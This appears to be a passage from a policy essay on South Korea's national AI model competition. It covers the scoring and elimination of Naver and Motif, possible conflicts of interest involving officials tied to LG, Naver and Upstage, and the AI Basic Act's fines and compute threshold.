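In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. LG had the highest benchmark score. Naver failed on originality because its model used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba to process images. The ministry then held an extra call for entrants and added a second start-up, Motif Technologies.

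For the next stage, the ministry allocated 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert judgment and 25 to users' ratings. Artificial Analysis, an outside company, supplied the index used for 25 of the benchmark points, and a state agency ran the tests for the other 15. AI specialists gave 15 of the user points. The other 10 came from 200 members of the public, whom the ministry had recruited to match the population by age and sex.

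On August 18 it eliminated Motif, although Motif's model had done best on the outside index. The scores below are from Choi, Ahn and Seo's *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개* (2026), and the index results are from iNews24's *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (2026).

| | Outside index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SK Telecom** | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
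| **Upstage** | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| **LG AI Research** | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| **Motif** | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif was eliminated because of its user ratings. On benchmarks and expert judgment alone, LG would have come last with 50.1 points, behind Motif's 51.7. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had excellent benchmark results but scored lower on usability, which carried considerable weight.

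At first the ministry named only the three survivors. Two days later it released the top score in each category, and on August 27, after Motif asked for the full results and the other teams agreed, it published them. The ministry said it had settled the criteria in several rounds of talks with the teams, and that none had objected to the final version. This is reasonable evidence against the claim that officials changed the rules to save LG, but weaker evidence that the rules were good, because a company that depends on the ministry for computing power may not want to complain beforehand. The columnist Ahn Kwang-seop (2026), in *독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것*, thought any elimination would have caused a row because the government had failed to define what kind of project it was running.

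### Favouritism and design

When Lee made the appointments, some observers predicted that certain companies would benefit. Naver seemed the most likely to, because Ha was in the president's office and two other former Naver executives were in the cabinet. But Naver was eliminated in the first round, so Ha either did not want to fix the result in its favor or was unable to.

This is good evidence against simple favouritism towards Naver, but not much evidence either way about LG, which stayed in, or Upstage. It also doesn't show who benefited from the design of the contest. Someone who wanted to help large companies could do so without changing any scores, by giving more weight to things large companies do well, such as polished products, or by requiring so much computing power that few start-ups would apply.

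The results only partly fit that story. The originality rule eliminated a large company, and both start-ups scored higher than LG and SK Telecom on the outside index. Upstage also did nearly as well with users as the big companies. Motif's low rating may only mean that its model was harder to use, and its late entry can't have helped. I still want to know whether the public panel could see the companies' names, since LG and SK Telecom are household brands in South Korea and Motif is not. Drafts of the criteria from before and after Bae's arrival would be even more useful.

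### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's main AI law, the AI Basic Act, came into force on January 22, 2026. Parliament had passed it in December 2024, before Lee was elected, so neither man was in government at the time. The law requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, puts extra duties on high-impact uses such as medical devices, and makes developers of the most powerful models manage the risks those models pose. The maximum fine is 30 million won.

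At his hearing in July 2025, Bae told a lawmaker that he supported revising the law to suspend the fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*). His ministry later gave companies a grace period of at least a year. This benefited every AI company in the country, including LG, for which a fine of about $20,000 would be negligible. Small companies, which feared the paperwork and uncertainty more, had also asked for time. Bae's position therefore looks more like support for light rules across the industry than a favour to LG.

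The threshold for safety duties could matter more. The decree the ministry drafted applies them only to models whose training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's figure. A Korean model that uses 30 billion parameters for each word fragment and trains on 10 trillion fragments would need about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate, less than 2 percent of the threshold. The rule therefore exempts models of the size that Korean teams have been building, including LG's. But California uses the same number in its frontier law, and President Biden used it in his 2023 order, so officials had an obvious precedent unrelated to LG.

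The recusal law exempts general rules, so it probably didn't require Bae to step aside from the decree. Ha had an opportunity to influence both decisions as head of the vice ministers' council, but there is no public evidence of what, if anything, he advised.

### Leaving a company or staying in it

Ha and Bae had much less to gain from their decisions than part-time American advisers who kept their companies, such as Musk, who was still running xAI when people in government began looking at its models. A Korean official who has sold their shares in a former employer doesn't profit when that company wins a grant.

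However, full-time officials like Bae have more power than Huang because they can sign decrees instead of trying to persuade a president. They may also hope to return to their old companies, so for three years after leaving office, senior South Korean officials need approval to join companies closely related to their recent work.

Both men accepted their posts despite the stricter rules, though Ha admitted that he had first worried about salary and stock options. Two cases are too few to tell how many others would have refused.

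The Ministry of Science and ICT's *CV Kyunghoon BAE Minister of Science and ICT Korea* (2026) shows that Bae also advised the previous government while he was running LG AI Research, joining its National AI Committee in 2024. In 2025 he also chaired an AI policy committee for the software industry's association. If LG's interests ever influenced his advice, that was more likely to happen then, when LG was paying him.

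### How far the stakes explain the outcome

Ha had a stake in Upstage until the trust sold his shares, while Bae's only known tie is to his former employer. Bae was involved in the competition at least as head of the ministry responsible for it, but there is no evidence that either man scored a model or chose a team. Of the companies linked to the two men, LG and Upstage survived and Naver lost.

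The competition would very probably have happened without Ha and Bae. The previous government had announced a similar project in February 2025, and the ministry opened applications on June 20, three days before Lee nominated Bae. Both men had long argued for a Korean model, and Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo from Naver and Bae Kyunghoon from LG Take the Lead* reported that Lee shared this view. He seems to have hired them partly because they already supported his plans.

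It is harder to say whether a minister from outside the industry would have chosen the same criteria or been as quick to suspend the fines. LG AI Research is one of the three remaining teams, from which the ministry plans to choose the final two at the end of 2026.
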